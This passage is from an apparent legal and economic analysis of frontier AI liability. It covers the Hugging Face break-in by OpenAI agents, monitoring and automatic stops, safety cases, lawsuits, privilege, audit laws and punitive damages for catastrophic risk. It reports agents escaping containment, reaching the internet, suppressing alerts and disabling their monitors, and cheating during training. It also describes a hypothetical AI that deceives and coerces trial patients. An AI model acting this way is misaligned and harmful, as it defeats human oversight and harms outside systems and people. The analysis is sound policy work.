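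These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments, but they fit AISI's finding that clearer instructions made GPT-6 Astra attack far less often. The main drawback is the extra computing the reviewing model needs. Instructions still should not be the only barrier, because METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

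### Stopping a run automatically

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff received the alert of 27 June and let the run continue.

OpenAI has since changed the default, so that teams are expected to pause an activity unless they can establish that the alarm is false. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to check the alarm. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI announced this in August, along with plans for a system that would end a test if nobody responded to a page. If California's account is right, the September run shows why stopping tests automatically matters, because the monitor worked quickly but the agent kept running while people decided what to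 do.

Automatic stops waste computing time when the alarm is false. Suppose a training run costs $2 million a day and each false alarm stops it for half an hour. A hundred false alarms a year would cost about $4.2 million. The stops would be worth that cost if they cut the yearly chance of a $500 million harm by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Stopping a small test costs far less, so a developer could set a much more sensitive alarm for a hacking test than for its largest training run.

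Agents must not be able to switch off the systems that monitor them. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A shutdown mechanism controlled by separate hardware or a separate account would be harder to disable, though someone would have to maintain and test it.

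### Reviews before use and before training

A review before internal use covers models that a developer does not plan to release. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face, and only a small number of staff used it, so a review held only before release would not have covered it. OpenAI's current procedure includes a review before internal use.

Such a review could have revealed that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training, as OpenAI found when it later searched the training records. Reviewers might then have demanded stricter containment or refused to let staff use the model.

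The main cost of a review is the delay. If a new model would save each of 1,000 engineers an hour a day, and their time is worth $150 an hour, a review lasting ten working days would cost $1.5 million. Reviewers need test results before they can approve a model, so someone has to run it first. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such a test. A developer therefore needs strict containment before the review as well as after it.

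Reviewing a finished model also comes too late to prevent accidents during training. A developer can address these with a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Before a large training run, the developer would set out what could go wrong, which safeguards should prevent it, how it knows those safeguards work, and what would make it stop the run. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

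OpenAI trained its research model while agents were already using the download service to communicate and access the internet. Under a safety case that treated unauthorised internet access as a reason to stop, OpenAI would have had to decide in May whether to stop. To make a new safety case before testing resumed on 7 July, it would have had to explain why agents that had taken over the service once could not do it again.

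If five specialists spent four weeks writing the document at $150 an hour, it would cost $120,000, or 0.04% of a $300 million training run. Delaying the run because the evidence is poor would cost more.

A safety case can also become a formality. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI team eager to start training could make the same mistake, so someone outside the team should have the power to reject its safety case.

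### What the pauses cost

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it began a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release. After the September incident it stopped training its most capable models. A spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* said the company would not resume until it had more safeguards. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers.

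The engineers' time is the easiest cost to estimate. At $150 an hour, 150 people working 40 hours a week cost $900,000 a week, not counting the value of the other work they would have done. Idle computers could cost much more. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 came to about $49 million a day. If a company with those expenses left a tenth of its capacity unused for two weeks, it would waste about $69 million. In practice, it would use most of the computers for other work, and the main loss would be the delay to its next model.

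That delay is hard to measure from outside. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after announcing the September pause. The pauses also came after embarrassing incidents, so they don't show how much either company would have given up voluntarily to prevent the first incident. They do suggest that early precautions would have been much less disruptive. Stopping one ExploitGym run on 27 June would have delayed some test results, whereas the attack eventually interrupted much of OpenAI's most advanced work.

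### Liability when nobody has bought anything

Hugging Face would struggle to sue OpenAI over a design defect because OpenAI had never sold the research model. Plaintiffs still have several legal ways to challenge how a developer trains and tests its models, and three groups have tried them in San Francisco.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September | OpenAI | An order against unauthorised access to computers |
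| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | A halt to developing and deploying new models |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Changes in OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

None of these suits seeks damages for Hugging Face, which is not a party to LASST's case. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the June alert or after the July outage. Stopping would have imposed little burden on OpenAI, which concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

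OpenAI could reply that it did stop testing, fixed every weakness it knew of and could not have predicted the new one. That is reasonable as to the particular flaw, but a court would ask whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, and agents had escaped before. It is harder to predict how a court would rule on causation, because a short stop in June might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI would probably have fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing, as it did in July. Hugging Face would do better to argue that OpenAI should have had its current monitoring system earlier, together with a rule requiring staff to act on its alerts.

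Hugging Face would also have to show that it suffered the right kind of damage. The clinic in the worm example had wrecked computers, but Hugging Face may have lost mostly staff time spent replacing credentials and investigating, which a court might treat as purely financial loss.

Computer-access law fits the event more closely because it prohibits the break-in itself. LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, but that law is aimed at people who act knowingly. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which roughly means deliberately avoiding the truth.

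California's autonomy rule stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents caused the harm on their own, but it does not prove what any employee knew. The warnings in May and June help LASST. The repairs in July help OpenAI, since a company that investigates a problem and tries to fix it does not look wilfully blind. A court could avoid the question of what employees knew by attributing the agents' knowledge to the company, but that would be a large step that would affect every business that uses agents.

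LASST brings this claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they have lost money or property. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, provided the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. The four organisations suing five developers make a similar claim, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*.

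The attorney general does not need to show such a loss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. California seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. An order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost much more.

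The attorney general's other claim is public nuisance. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI can reply that hacking tests help it decide which safeguards the public needs, but the court could accept this and still order OpenAI to run them more safely. California courts have allowed broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay for cleaning up lead paint, because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was already in homes, whereas much of California's case against OpenAI concerns attacks that might happen later.

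The four organisations ask for something much broader. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that developers have no reliable way to control their systems and should therefore stop developing the most advanced ones. To grant this, a judge would have to decide whether a whole industry should continue its main activity, and courts usually avoid such decisions. LASST's request is easier to grant because it mostly asks OpenAI to obey an existing law, but the order might change little unless the court also specified which precautions OpenAI must take.

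OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". It told the Associated Press that California appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's point that other laboratories have identified the same problem, but other companies' failures would not by themselves make OpenAI's testing reasonable.

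As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of these claims. Florida may get a ruling sooner in its suit over ChatGPT. In September, it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, National Law Review reports. That request was still pending when the four organisations filed their suit.

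## How test results and safety measures are used in court

A developer that tests a model carefully creates evidence that it took care, but also a dated record of the model's faults and of who knew about them. If the model later injures someone, the developer's lawyers will want to show the jury how much testing the company did, and the plaintiff's lawyers what the tests found. Both sides could use OpenAI's records from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, which cover both the June alert and the July repairs.

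### Why a developer might prefer not to know

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A test report that describes a fault makes it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable and that the company should have acted. If managers released the product anyway, the plaintiff can also ask for punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has no such report to hand over, so liability might give companies a reason not to test.

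The Ford Pinto case shows how damaging a company's own test results can be in court. In 1972 a car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had already shown that the fuel tank could fail in low-speed collisions, and the company could have fixed the problem for a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

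The appeals court also condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits. If a company applies the Hand test in advance, its calculations may look callous to a jury. In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi found that a careful cost-benefit analysis did not protect a company from mock jurors' punitive awards, and could increase them.

Ford's tests counted against the company because it sold the car without fixing the fuel tank. If it had moved or shielded the tank, the same tests would have been evidence of care. The argument against testing is therefore strongest for a company that doesn't expect to act on the results.

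### The duty to test

A company can be liable even if it never learned that its product was dangerous. Clarence Borel died of a disease caused by more than 30 years of work with asbestos insulation. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the manufacturers. The court held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who would have kept up with the research on asbestos. It also said that manufacturers must test their products in proportion to the danger. None of these manufacturers had ever tested how its products affected the workers who used them.

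Under that approach, a plaintiff can use a company's failure to run a test as evidence against it. A developer would have to put much more effort into testing an agent that can break into computers than a program that corrects spelling. A frontier developer would struggle to claim that it lacked the expertise, since it employs many of the people who design the tests.

Avoiding safety tests can increase a developer's liability. In 1985 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson over a case of toxic shock syndrome from tampons, partly because the company had done too little safety testing despite complaints from customers. A developer that cancelled a test because it feared the result would face a similar argument, especially if an email recorded that reason.

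If a developer avoids a test, the flaw remains and other people may find it. Government institutes and research groups already test commercial models, and a plaintiff's expert could do the same. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine how an AI system operates and treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. An expert could then show that a safeguard was missing without any internal documents. The proposal is less helpful to a plaintiff when the safeguard existed but managers had ignored a warning that it was weak.

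Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would lead to $200 million in damages. A $1 million test would certainly find the fault, and fixing it would cost $5 million. Testing, and fixing the fault if there is one, costs $1.5 million on average. Not testing costs an average of $20 million if courts always hold the developer liable, and $4 million even if they excuse the developer four times out of five because it didn't know about the fault.

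The result changes if the fix also requires a delay that costs $100 million. Testing and fixing then costs $11.5 million on average, so the developer saves money by not testing unless it expects courts to hold it liable at least 57.5% of the time. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage a test when a fault would be expensive to fix and courts would not expect developers to run the test. This is a bigger concern for novel alignment research than for ordinary red-teaming.

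### Florida and the internal warnings

Florida's suit against OpenAI may show how much weight courts give to warnings from a developer's own staff. The state alleges that OpenAI suppressed such warnings, and its claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). If Florida proves the allegation, the warnings could support the negligence claim by showing that OpenAI foresaw the danger. For the misrepresentation claim, the state could compare the warnings with OpenAI's public statements at the time. The warnings matter least for strict liability, which depends mainly on whether ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous.

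A warning may be wrong, and a large company may receive many that conflict. The jury would need to know how specific these warnings were, who read them and what OpenAI did next. National Law Review advises developers to keep thorough records of safety reviews and red-teaming as their first line of defence. This is good advice if the records also cover the company's response. A company can defend itself much more easily if it investigated a warning and fixed the problem, or had reasons for deciding that no fix was needed, than if it did not respond.

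A plaintiff may not need the company's records to start a case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's risks, according to Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI. Once a claim survives that early stage, the plaintiff can get access to the records through discovery.

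### What privilege covers

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that the company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, although a court can order disclosure of some of it if the other side has a substantial need. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an engineer emails a lawyer to ask about the legal risk of a model that failed 8% of its safety tests, the plaintiff usually can't get the email but can question the engineer under oath about how often the model failed and demand the test logs.

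Some companies hire investigators through a law firm in the hope that they won't have to disclose the results in a lawsuit. Capital One tried this after a data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered it to hand over the report by Mandiant, a security company. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the court concluded that it would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, its regulators and its accountant.

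Red-teaming before release would be even harder to keep privileged, because it is a normal part of developing a model. Secrecy also has drawbacks for the company. Engineers cannot fix a fault if only the lawyers may read about it, and the company usually cannot show the jury the favourable parts of an investigation while withholding the rest as privileged. The company also must not destroy relevant evidence once it expects a suit. If it does so deliberately, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable.

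Legislators could create a legal privilege for AI testing. Nearly every state protects the records of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes, so that doctors will speak frankly. The same protection might encourage AI developers to test more, but would make it harder for injured people to prove what a developer knew. A narrower privilege could protect staff's opinions about a fault while leaving test results available.

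### Repairs after an injury

A developer that improves its product after an accident may worry that a jury will treat the improvement as an admission of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.

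The plaintiff can still use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. If the developer disputes that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff can also show that the developer later adopted it. The developer can often prevent this by conceding that the precaution was possible but arguing that it wasn't worth its cost.

The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. In federal court, the parents of a child who died that spring could not use the launch to prove that the earlier version was defective. Someone injured that December could cite the controls, for example to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and had not done enough. Many courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it, so a jury might see a report on what went wrong, such as the one OpenAI published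 about Hugging Face, even if evidence of the repairs was excluded.

State courts have their own versions of the rule. California excludes evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the exclusion does not apply to strict product liability claims. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more injuries and suits, to keep a repair out of evidence in one case. The decision matters for the chatbot suits because the Raines and other families have sued OpenAI in California. The court's reasoning also suggests that a company with millions of users has a strong reason to find and fix faults, even if one plaintiff benefits from the evidence.

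### Rivals' safeguards and a developer's own policies

Most federal courts apply Rule 407 only to changes the defendant made. A plaintiff suing OpenAI who can't use its later safeguard to prove a defect may therefore be able to use one that Anthropic adopted. A competitor's practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, as other tugs' radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*, but it isn't conclusive.

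Evidence of a competitor's safeguard is strongest if the competitor was using it before the injury, on a similar model, and had published how well it worked and what it cost. For instance, an expert could use Anthropic's figures for its classifiers as a rough estimate of the safeguard's cost when applying the Hand test to another developer. The defendant could reply that its model works differently or that its customers need answers the classifier would block. If the safeguard appeared only after the injury, it would be weak evidence of what the defendant should have done earlier.

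A developer's own policy can be even more persuasive, because the company has already decided that the precaution was sensible. OpenAI's published procedure includes a safety review before staff use a new model for practical work. If a future model harmed outsiders during such work without this review, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the review was unnecessary. Courts generally treat a breach of company policy as evidence of negligence but not proof. New York's courts disregard a policy to the extent that it demands more than reasonable care, so that companies aren't punished for setting themselves high standards.

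In states without that protection, a developer may be tempted to promise as little as possible. New statutes limit this tactic. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that, from 2028, Illinois will require a framework that covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions that go with them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so if it dropped a precaution shortly before an accident, its explanation would be public.

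### California's new audit laws

An outside audit may be more credible than a developer's own tests, because the auditor has less reason to flatter the company. California enacted two laws on such audits in September 2026, though neither requires a developer to have one. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates expert auditors called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, prohibits unregistered people from conducting audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

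The original version of SB 813 would have protected developers much more than later versions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill and the first major amendment, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) covers the changes made the following summer.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a suit for harm caused by AI |
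|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A court presumes that the developer of a certified model took due care, unless contrary evidence rebuts this |
| June 2026 | An audit has no stated effect, and breaching a standard does not by itself create liability |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

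The presumption in the May 2025 version would have given developers only limited protection. A plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, and under that draft could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would also have been little help against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on lack of care.

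The enacted wording, as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces it, helps a developer even less. It applies to "the fact that an audit has been performed", whatever the audit found. An audit that described a serious fault could therefore help the plaintiff if the developer didn't fix it. The audit must also follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but BSA, a software industry group, says August amendments removed the provisions for the state to develop its own safety standards. The state agency must still identify existing standards when it sets criteria for auditors, and courts may have to decide whether those count.

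Mondaq (2026) says the clause is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts probably could have done so without the clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, noted that courts can already consider whether a company followed meaningful industry standards. The clause may help a developer if the other side argues that an audit is irrelevant and should be kept out of evidence, but it doesn't set how much weight the jury must give the audit.

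An audit under AB 1405 will create another record. Mondaq reports that the audit must cover deficiencies, ways to correct them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Before commissioning an audit, a developer should therefore set aside money and time for fixing any deficiencies.

### Annual audits in Illinois

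Illinois has gone further. From 2028, it will require frontier developers whose corporate group has more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must check the developer's compliance with the state's AI safety law and assess its internal controls.

The auditor must explain any deviation from the law and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send the report to the state, and must keep it for the life of the model plus five years. Levi and colleagues report that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties are small for a company this large. Published findings could cost it more, because an injured person can't sue under the law but might still cite the findings as evidence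 of negligence.

A favourable audit will help in only some cases. The Illinois law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could comply fully and still sell a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. The auditor also mainly checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so the audit may not reveal that the framework was too weak.

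### Should certified care protect a developer?

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that juries are poorly suited to setting safety standards for AI. Juries decide what care was reasonable only after someone has been injured, and they may be judging engineering choices made years earlier, in a field that has since changed. By then, other developers can learn little from the verdict about what they should do. Fathom wants experts to keep the standards up to date and give companies clear, affordable ways to meet them in advance, while leaving plaintiffs some access to the courts.

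Legal protection would give developers a reason to join such a scheme. It could also make them less afraid of testing, because a fault they reported to the certifier and fixed would count in their favour. Some proposals would require much less of developers in return for protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing a protocol is much weaker evidence of care than having an expert check it.

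The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that, under the original SB 813, the developer of a certified model would have little financial reason to do more than the minimum, even if a new danger appeared. It also objected that the bill would protect businesses using the model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death.

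Certifiers might also compete for customers by lowering their standards. The committee noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier, and that the bill relied on certifiers to audit their own independence. The enacted law forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer. Free help from a developer can raise similar doubts. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but few independent groups could have paid for that much computing themselves.

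An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013, suggests that how auditors are paid affects how honestly they report. The factories in the study normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of them, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and occasionally checked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. AI safety is harder to measure than factory emissions, but the payment system would be easy to copy. Anthropic has proposed pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

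American law gives strong protection to some products that pass a demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device should have been safer. The Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. AI has no comparable review yet. Industry groups quoted by the Assembly committee called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it had too few standards and resources for such complex work.

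A more modest reward would be protection from punitive damages. Some states, including New Jersey and Ohio, limit those damages for drugs with federal approval, unless the manufacturer withheld important information from the regulator. Under a similar rule for AI, developers could disclose and fix faults with less fear of punishment, but would still have to compensate the people their models injure.

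## Harms too large to pay for, and insurance

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm it caused, but the victims can't collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. Shavell showed in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that such a defendant tends to take too little care, because it weighs the cost of a precaution against its own possible losses, which are smaller than its victims'.

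The filter described earlier costs $40 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm by cutting the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, a developer with only $2.5 billion to lose would expect to pay $50 million a year without the filter and $25 million with it. It would leave the filter out, because spending $40 million would save it only $25 million. Under negligence, a developer with the filter owes nothing, so the filter would save it the full $50 million of expected liability, and it would buy the filter.

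| What the developer can lose | Yearly saving from the filter under negligence | Yearly saving under strict liability | Does it pay $40m for the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $100m | $50m | Under both rules |
| $2.5bn | $50m | $25m | Only under negligence |
| $1bn | $20m | $10m | Under neither |

The filter saves the developer more than it costs only if the developer has at least $2 billion to lose under negligence, or $4 billion under strict liability. This weakens the case for strict liability, at least for firms between those two thresholds and for precautions that a court can easily identify. But negligence keeps this advantage only if courts reliably hold careless developers liable. If they do so less than 80% of the time, the developer with $2.5 billion will skip the filter under negligence too.

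A judgment-proof developer also has too little reason to withhold a model. Suppose the model earns $80 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer with $2.5 billion releases it without the filter and expects to pay $50 million in damages, keeping $30 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so society has a net loss of $20 million.

However, the possibility of bankruptcy also makes care cheaper for the developer. Victims of a bankrupt developer take whatever it has left, so they bear part of the cost of the care it has already paid for. This effect is small when accidents are rare. In the example, it is worth 1% of $40 million, or $400,000 a year.

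Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in studies of pollution. One of these studies, by Ringleb and Wiggins, found that the number of small companies in hazardous industries grew as liability increased, apparently because large companies were moving dangerous work to smaller ones. An AI company could similarly have a subsidiary with few assets run its riskiest tests, although courts sometimes make a parent company pay if it has abused the arrangement.

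### Which developers could pay

Trout asked which frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most commercial insurance that any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many of the start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money from investors at a very bad time.

Those financial figures are now out of date. Anthropic's $112.4 billion in cash would pay for the $5 billion harm many times over, but the company has also made large spending commitments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business by 2029. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. A disaster caused by its own model would probably drive customers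 away while those payments still came due, and in a bankruptcy the victims would have to share what was left with other creditors.

Even the richest developer is judgment-proof, or unable to pay full damages, in a large enough disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic's cash would cover 90% of the first and 0.7% of the second. A precaution that removed a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic would be worth $1.6 billion a year to society, but it would save a developer with $112.4 billion to lose only about $11 million a year in expected liability.

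Trout nevertheless concludes that limited assets are not the main reason frontier developers take too little care. The simple model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has now, but its leaders also care about future profits and winning the race to build more powerful systems. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more of the blame on competition and overconfident founders. If he is right, making sure that developers can pay would compensate more victims, but it would change developers' behaviour less than the table suggests.

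### Charging for disasters that have not happened

No court can award damages after human extinction, and after a lesser catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay them. Weil proposes charging the developer in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that have something in common with the catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. If training and releasing that system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would have the developer pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, divided among the injured patients.

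He sets out the division in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $8m |
| N | Expected harm, from everything the developer did wrong, that no court could ever make it pay for | $1bn |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $2m |
| CT | Total expected harm that courts can make the developer pay for | $100m |
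| EP | How closely the uncompensable risk follows this plaintiff's kind of injury | 0.2 |
| EA | The average of that figure over all the compensable injuries | 0.5 |

The last two figures are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If the same precautions cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

In the example, N could be a one-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. The plaintiff suffered 2% of the compensable harm, so her share before adjustment would be $20 million. But her injury is only 0.4 times as strongly connected to the catastrophe as the average, so she gets $8 million. The connection might be this weak if the model gave her the wrong dose of a medicine, since a better medical filter would have prevented that mistake without making the model any less likely to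 seize control of a laboratory. If her injury had an EP of 1, as it might if the model had deceived her deliberately, she would get $40 million.

The awards add up to N. If the compensable harm has only two EP values, 0.2 and 1, an average of 0.5 means that $62.5 million of the harm has an EP of 0.2 and $37.5 million has an EP of 1. The first group of plaintiffs would receive $250 million in punitive damages, and the second would receive $750 million.

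This changes which precautions are worth paying for. A filter that halved the compensable harm would save the developer $50 million in compensatory damages but leave total punitive damages at $1 billion. Research into why the model deceives people would save $200 million if it cut N by a fifth, even if it prevented none of the ordinary injuries. Making a model's reasoning readable, containing it strictly or deciding not to train it would also save the developer money in a way that ordinary damages don't provide for.

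N is hard to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If both chances were 1% and the damage were $10 trillion, that route would add $1 billion to N. If the second chance were 0.1%, it would add $100 million. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be fairly sure that the second chance was below even 0.1%, and the model might recognise the tests. The list would also be incomplete, so Weil treats the sum as a minimum.

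He would let the jury choose N from the range of estimates that a reasonable person could have reached when the developer trained or released the model, without using the injury itself as evidence. But that range could be enormous. With the other values unchanged, the first plaintiff would receive $80,000 if N were $10 million and $800 million if N were $100 billion. A developer might also run fewer evaluations of catastrophic risk if it expected plaintiffs to use the results to estimate N.

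A developer could also try to prevent small failures while leaving the large risk alone. If no one is injured, no one can sue, and the developer pays nothing towards N. How serious this problem is depends on how the jury measures CT. If the jury uses the harm the developer could have expected beforehand, an unlucky developer pays more than N and a lucky one pays less, but the average payment is N. Weil suggests that in practice the jury would use the harm the system actually did. In that case, if the model has only an even chance of injuring anyone before a catastrophe, the developer expects to pay half of N. It can reduce even that by training away the minor incidents that would have warned everyone else.

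Weil acknowledges this danger, which is why he gives so much weight to EP. If the cheapest way to prevent the small failure also reduces the large risk, suppressing small failures does some good. If it does little to reduce the large risk, the award is small, so a developer gains less by suppressing the small failure. He also accepts that his scheme would work badly if disasters came without smaller failures first.

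Weil's plan would require major changes to American law. It would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes. The Constitution also sets limits that an ordinary statute can't remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards going much beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would be valid. The $8 million award is four times the plaintiff's loss, but the $40 million award is twenty times, so the limit would restrict awards in exactly the cases that Weil most wants to punish. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the suit, and N consists almost entirely of such harm.

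Finally, a developer's assets can again be too small to cover what it owes. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Anthropic could just about pay $80 billion in cash, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths, but not $800 billion, the expected loss from a one-in-100,000 chance.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but there is not enough of it for the worst cases. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review reports that Anthropic also said it might be unable to get some AI coverage on reasonable terms, or at all.

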